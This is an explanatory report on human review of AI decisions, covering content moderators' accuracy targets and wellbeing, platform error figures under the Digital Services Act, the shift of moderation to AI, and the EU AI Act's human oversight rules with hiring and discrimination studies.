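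A 95% accuracy target is hard to apply fairly to one person. If an auditor checks 50 decisions, a moderator who is right 95% of the time will score below the target in 46% of audits by chance. Even a moderator who is right 97% of the time will miss it in 19% of audits.

The target also becomes harder to meet as AI handles more of the easy posts. The table shows this for a hypothetical moderator who judges 99% of easy posts and 80% of hard ones correctly.

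| | Easy posts | Hard posts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI takes most easy posts | 900 | 100 | 97.1% |
| Afterwards | 100 | 100 | 89.5% |

The moderator is as skilled as before and makes the same 20 mistakes on hard posts, but now falls well short of the 95% target. A fixed limit on handling time would cause a similar problem, because hard posts usually take longer. An employer that keeps the old targets may conclude that its moderators have become worse, or push them to hurry through the posts that most need thought.

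### Greyscale and blurring

Some platforms let moderators view disturbing images in greyscale or with a blur. *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports a trial of both with moderators doing their real jobs. The moderators reviewed unaltered images for two weeks, then greyscale images (76 people) or fully blurred ones (37 people) for another two. Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blurring, which moderators found frustrating. Negative feelings did not change reliably in either group.

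This is rare evidence from the workplace, but every moderator saw the ordinary images first, so something other than the images could also have changed between the two periods. The moderators could also tell why the images were changed, and their expectations may have improved their answers.

A blur that moderators can adjust might protect them without hiding what they need to see. In a later experiment, six groups of mock moderators saw ordinary images, images with a fixed blur, or blurred images they could reveal by clicking, hovering over part of the image, or using a slider. Accuracy fell as the fixed blur became stronger. The adjustable blurs reduced the emotional impact without reducing speed or accuracy. People who used the slider, for example, felt more positive afterwards than those who saw ordinary images.

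More recent experiments with fixed changes to images found no such benefit. Researchers randomly assigned 309 people recruited online to judge 32 images, most of them disturbing, in ordinary, greyscale or blurred form. Anxiety and negative feelings rose about equally in all three groups. The groups also had similar numbers of intrusive memories (unwanted recollections of the images) during five minutes of neutral reading afterwards.

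In a second experiment, 365 people chose the format themselves, and 70% chose ordinary images. About half of those who did wanted to judge accurately. Most of those who chose greyscale, and about half of those who chose blurring, said it made the images less upsetting. But their anxiety rose as much as everyone else's, possibly because people imagine what they cannot see. Those with blurred images reported trying hard to picture the details.

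Accuracy hardly differed between formats, but this was a weak test. On average, participants caught more than 13 of the 14 clearest violations in every format, which left little room for a difference to appear.

Researchers have tried a similar idea on text, with a tool that softened hateful comments for 80 people in a simulated moderation task. Participants felt no better and no less tired than a comparison group, although in interviews they described the tool as a buffer. They judged the comments as accurately as the comparison group and caught slightly more of the hateful ones.

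In both the image and the text experiments, people believed a display protected them when the measurements showed no benefit. Employers therefore cannot rely on moderators' opinions alone to judge whether a display works. Adjustable blurring has the best results so far, but the recent image experiments did not include it. Each session in those experiments lasted around half an hour, so a small benefit that builds up over months could also have gone unnoticed.

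### Moderators' health

Lawsuits have produced much of the public evidence of lasting harm to moderators. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle *Scola v. Facebook*, in which American moderators said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and similar injuries. The settlement also provided for regular counselling and for display options such as greyscale. In a later case in Kenya, a psychiatrist diagnosed PTSD in more than 140 former Facebook moderators.

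These diagnoses show that many people were ill, but not how common PTSD is among moderators. The people examined in Kenya were suing over their work, and they were not compared with similar workers in other jobs. A better study would assess moderators when they are hired, follow them and a comparison group for several years, and include those who leave.

The image experiments show an immediate effect, because researchers measured the same people before and after viewing the images. Among participants who chose greyscale or blurred images, anxiety rose by about 4.5 points on a scale from 6 to 24. A moderator who reviews 700 posts a day gets through 32 in about 22 minutes, though most will be less disturbing than those in the experiment.

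Distress might lead a moderator to look away too soon and miss a violation, or to remove borderline posts to be safe. A moderator who has seen thousands of hateful comments may also come to find them normal, and so need stronger evidence before removing one. None of these experiments lasted long enough to test for these effects.

Figures for staff turnover would also help, because employers lose the judgement of experienced moderators who leave. The European reports give only the number of moderators in each period, which stays the same if 500 people leave and the company hires 500 others.

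### Numbers and error rates in the European reports

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many moderators they have and how accurate their automated systems are. TikTok had 6,354 moderators for the EU in the first half of 2024, according to *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight* (Kroet, 2024). Two years later it had 3,738, which was 41% fewer than in 2024 but 64 more than in the previous half-year.

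Comparisons between platforms are less reliable because a moderator who speaks several languages may appear in the figures for each language, and some of Meta's moderators also review posts from outside the EU. The number of English-proficient moderators X reported was higher than its total number of moderators.

The error rates are for the automated systems, not the people. Precision is the share of the system's removals that were right, and the reports call the hit rate "recall". These are some of the figures Trujillo and colleagues collected for the second half of 2025.

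| Platform | Precision | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 97% | 73% |
| TikTok | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube, users' posts | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube, advertisements | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Facebook also reported an overall accuracy of 100% after rounding, which is possible despite its low hit rate because nearly all posts are harmless.

The platforms probably do not all define "hit rate" the same way. TikTok's 93.8% matches the share of violating content that, according to Social Media Today, its systems handled without human review in that period. This suggests that TikTok counted only violations that its systems or moderators found, so a harmful video that nobody noticed would not lower the figure.

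High precision can still leave many mistakes for people to correct. TikTok removed about 112 million items in those six months, roughly 105 million of them automatically. If 2.4% of the automatic removals were wrong, TikTok wrongly removed about 2.5 million items this way.

### What an overturned appeal measures

Users in the EU can challenge a platform's decision through its internal complaints system. In the first two years of the Digital Services Act, users contested 165 million decisions, and platforms overturned about 30% of them, or almost 50 million (Pingen, *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The European Commission presents this figure as evidence that users are exercising their rights (*Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions*, 2026).

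If 30% of appeals succeed, the error rate across all decisions may still be different, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they will win. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, users appeal against 50,000 of the removals, and the platform reverses 15,000. With these same appeals, the true error rate would be about 2.5% if 1% of the removals that nobody appealed were also wrong, and 11% if 10% of them were.

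Agarwal and colleagues at Meta propose using reversals as a minimum instead of an estimate. Some reversals do not correct a mistake, for instance when the user supplies new evidence or the platform restores a post out of goodwill. If R is the number of reversals and ε is the share of this kind, then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × R.

Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong, then reverses 47,000 out of a million. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36.2% of the reversals were not real corrections. This holds however many wronged users did not complain, because further mistakes could only raise the total. The method works only if the reversals belong to the same million removals and the second reviewer applied the same standard as the first. Agarwal and colleagues present the method as theory and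 have not tested it on a platform's data.

A low number of reversals is weak evidence that a platform makes few mistakes. Users may not know that they can appeal, or may find it too difficult. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Commission has made a preliminary finding that Meta's mechanisms for challenging decisions do not comply with the Act. A platform that makes appeals harder will have fewer reversals even if it makes just as many mistakes. The person who hears the appeal may also misunderstand a rule in the same way as the first reviewer and repeat the error.

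Appeals could give moderators the feedback that many other reviewers lack, but only about posts they wrongly removed, not harmful ones they left up. Moderators who heard only about successful appeals would learn to remove fewer posts. A platform could balance this by also telling them when a post they approved was later reported and found to be a violation. But as classifiers make more of the first decisions, more of the successful appeals correct a classifier's mistake rather than a moderator's, and the moderator who decides such an appeal may never learn whether they decided it correctly.

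### Moving review to AI

TikTok announced in August 2025 that it would lay off hundreds of moderators in London. *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* ("TikTok and Meta dismantle their moderation teams in Europe") (Israel, 2026) reports that further layoffs at the two companies have affected hundreds of workers in Ireland and Spain. The companies moved some of the work elsewhere, so AI did not replace all the lost jobs.

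Meta said in March 2026 that it would rely less on outside vendors, which have included Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) reports that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. Meta planned to raise that share to more than 90% for certain formats by the end of the year, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026).

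That target refers to workload, despite the word "staff" in Hutchinson's headline. Workload and staff numbers need not fall by the same amount. If AI handles 90% of posts and the rest take three times as long to review, on average, as posts did before, the hours of human work fall by 70%.

Meta gives accuracy, speed and language coverage as its reasons. In early tests, its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught, and they work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta promised to introduce each system only after it had consistently outperformed the existing methods.

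Another argument for replacing moderators with AI is that a classifier can't be traumatised. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a commentator who finds it inconsistent to condemn the harm to moderators and then complain when AI takes their jobs. But the two complaints are compatible if the remaining moderators have more work and less support, or if those who lose their jobs get no help with the harm already done.

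Ouazar objects that people protect the public from whatever the algorithms miss. Meta employees made a similar complaint to the Guardian in November 2026. They described "skeleton teams", some cut by half or two-thirds, and said that the AI often misses nuance, particularly in languages other than English. They also said that users now find it harder to get a wrong decision corrected (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

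Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Those are averages, so the AI could still do worse than people in some languages, as the employees say. The comparison also depends on the moderators' working conditions. A moderator with 20 seconds for each post may do worse than a classifier on cases they would get right in two minutes. To decide which posts still need a person, Meta would have to compare the AI with people separately for each language and type of case, and give the people enough time to judge.

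## The European Union's rules on human oversight

The EU's AI Act regulates the reviewer's job more directly than the Digital Services Act does, by requiring human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act divides responsibility for this oversight between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

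### What the system must allow people to do

Providers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists what reviewers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
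2. Remain aware that they may rely on its output too much (automation bias).
3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or similar procedure.

The provider can build human oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. How demanding they must be depends on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use.

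A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, these two people are gates, and the power to override or stop a system is a switch.

Suppose each of the two people checking a match wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If they make mistakes independently, both will confirm only 4% of false matches, but at least one will reject 19% of true ones. The protection is weaker if the same lookalikes fool both people. EU or national law can also waive the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can have very serious consequences.

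### What the deployer must arrange

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The European Commission's *Article 26* page also lists a duty to keep the system's automatic logs, generally for at least six months, which allows some asynchronous review.

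Deployers remain free to organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. A provider may therefore not know whether a deployer has one reviewer or twenty when it specifies that a trained person must check every recommendation.

### Dates, guidelines and standards

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for those systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

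The delay gives standards bodies time to write standards that set out how providers can comply. Once the EU publishes a reference to such a standard in its Official Journal, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. The standard may therefore matter more in practice than the short list in Article 14.

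A European draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared in Germany on 7 August 2026 and was open for comment until 7 October. The contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, has headings for overload, reaction time and testing for automation bias. For biometric identification, the list also includes reviewers' competence and their independence from each other. The standard is mainly for providers, so employers may still have little guidance on staffing.

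CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, have made an exception that lets AI standards skip the final vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. If the oversight standard skips the vote, a reviewer's objection to a missing workload limit might not affect the first version.

Official guidelines are also incomplete. The Commission published drafts on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. But Duball's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* describes them as a guide to which systems count as high-risk. The *Human oversight guideline* from Spain's AI agency, AESIA, offers practical but non-binding advice until standards are ready.

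### What the law leaves open

Articles 14 and 26 set no minimum hit rate or maximum false alarm rate for reviewers. They don't limit how many cases a person may review in an hour, and they don't require breaks or tests of whether reviewers catch errors. The EU regulates airport screeners much more precisely, with a 20-minute limit on continuous screening and a minimum hit rate on planted threats.

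The law could require each provider or deployer to choose a target hit rate, justify it and measure the result. A single target would not suit every system, because a hit rate of 90% might be acceptable for a tool that sorts routine enquiries but far too low for one that controls a dangerous machine.

The requirement to keep reviewers aware of automation bias is especially weak, because people can know about a bias and still be affected by it. Training did not fully protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial. Cognitive forcing may work better than a warning in a manual.

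*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily handle such requirements. A laboratory can test a stop button before a product goes on sale, but whether a tired employee will press it depends on the employee, the workload and the employer, which vary between customers.

Johann Laux said in a February 2026 podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute that a company could hand a reviewer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then tick a box to record that it had given instructions. The company would have to test the reviewer afterwards to find out whether the instructions worked. Laux acknowledged that such testing is slow and expensive, while checklists are cheap and easy to use widely.

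### Ranking job applicants

Under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change a system's classification, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*. An employer that buys software to rank applicants therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a recruiter make the final choice. The arrangements in the table are one way to meet the Act's requirements, though the Act does not prescribe them.

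| Requirement | Provider | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Understand limits and notice anomalies | Reports accuracy for different jobs and groups of applicants | Compares shortlisting rates between groups and reports problems |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Hides the ranking until the recruiter has recorded a view | Trains recruiters and gives them time to read applications |
| Interpret the output | Shows what raised or lowered an applicant's position | Checks that these factors matter for the job |
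| Override the output | Lets recruiters move applicants up or down, and holds rejection letters until then | Gives recruiters authority to disagree without penalty |
| Stop the system | Provides a way to return to an unranked list | Keeps enough staff to read applications by hand |

The employer must also tell applicants that it uses the system. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies often assume an organisational chart is enough to document their oversight. A chart can show who is responsible, but not whether that person has the training or time to find a mistake.

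Suppose 1,000 people apply and a recruiter spends four minutes on each of the top 100 applications, or nearly seven hours. If 5% of the other 900 applicants deserved a place on the shortlist, the recruiter would never see those 45 people. Reading all 900 applications would take another 60 hours. A random sample of 90 would take six hours and have about a 99% chance of including at least one of the 45. It would find only four or five of them on average, but it would alert the employer to the problem.

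Even a careful recruiter cannot see some faults by reviewing applications one at a time. If the software shortlists 60 of 500 men and 40 of 500 women, each decision may look reasonable on its own. Someone has to compare the totals and then find out whether the gap reflects discrimination or a difference in qualifications. The employer may need to assign this work to someone other than the recruiter.

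### When professionals oversaw a discriminatory AI

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination in hiring and lending. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for job performance. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back.

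The researchers then trained AI models to predict how well applicants would do. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality. Leaving these out does not guarantee fair results, because other characteristics such as income can differ between groups.

In the main experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers assigned 460 to decide alone, 474 to use a fair AI and 477 to use a generic one. Professionals with AI saw a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. Those with the generic AI had read that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed or how much that applicant had repaid.

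| Condition | Effect on choices |
|---|---|
| No AI | Professionals favoured women and Germans. |
| Fair AI | The preference for women disappeared, but bias by nationality did not fall. |
| Generic AI, which favoured men and Germans | Professionals discriminated against women and Italians. |

The professionals did not always follow the AI. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias.

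Frequent overrides are therefore not evidence of good oversight. The professionals rejected many recommendations, but not selectively enough to remove the discrimination. Even a weak influence can disadvantage a group if it pushes many decisions in the same direction.

The professionals' own preferences also affected their choices, about as strongly with AI as without it. A fair system can therefore lead to unfair decisions if its reviewers are biased, so an employer needs to examine the overrides as well as the recommendations.

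Professionals who resisted the generic AI in the experiment usually gave up money, so the results may reflect their willingness to put fairness first more than their ability to notice discrimination. But real recruiters can face similar pressure. In interviews, 13 participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

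People followed a biased AI more closely in a University of Washington experiment reported in HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Participants picked three of five candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. A recommendation could more easily sway their choice because they had little else to separate those four, whereas the professionals in the European study could weigh differences in education, income and interview scores.

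### Whether oversight rules can work

In 2022, Green argued that oversight rules can legitimise flawed systems because people cannot do what the rules assume. If a regulator allows a risky system only because a person will check it, and that person misses most of its errors, the public is less safe than if the regulator had refused the system. Laux adds that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human oversees it, so ineffective oversight also creates misplaced trust.

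Article 14 of the Act aims human oversight particularly at the risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements for high-risk systems, so a provider may not use a reviewer to excuse an otherwise unlawful product. But the provider can still count the reviewer as protection against the remaining risks without measuring how much the reviewer reduces them.

People's ability to oversee AI also varies. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while senior breast-screening readers in Britain rejected many of the AI's false alarms and still found cancers. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites child welfare experts in the UK who corrected wrong algorithmic advice. It also describes an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm.

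Others would fix the rules by specifying what reviewers need. Sterz and colleagues argued in 2024, according to Gaube and colleagues, that people can intervene effectively only if they understand when they need to act and have enough control to do so. Gaube and colleagues turn this into practical conditions. Reviewers must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They must also have the skill, authority and willingness to act, and an intervention must be feasible in the time available.

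The recruiter in the example would fail the first condition if the screen showed only the top 100 applicants. Showing a sample of the other 900 would help, but more training would not solve the problem. The employer could find such gaps with a template from Gaube and colleagues, which organisations use to record who monitors what, how they decide and what they can change. When the researchers applied the template to hiring, they found that two designated overseers might each leave responsibility to the other.

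Gaube and colleagues tried the template on four uses of AI, including air traffic control and insulin delivery. These exercises helped clarify responsibilities but did not measure whether the template reduced harm. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems of many interacting agents, and they leave open what should happen when no effective oversight is possible. Green's objection is strongest in those cases, because preparing reviewers better cannot make their oversight effective.

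Testing reviewers would help to tell the two situations apart. A provider could test typical users before selling a system, and each deployer could then use planted errors to test its own staff under their normal workload. If reviewers still missed too many errors after the deployer had improved their training and conditions, the deployer would need to add another safeguard or stop using the system. Reviewers in a permanent role would need repeated testing, since their skills, the AI and the cases it handles can all change.
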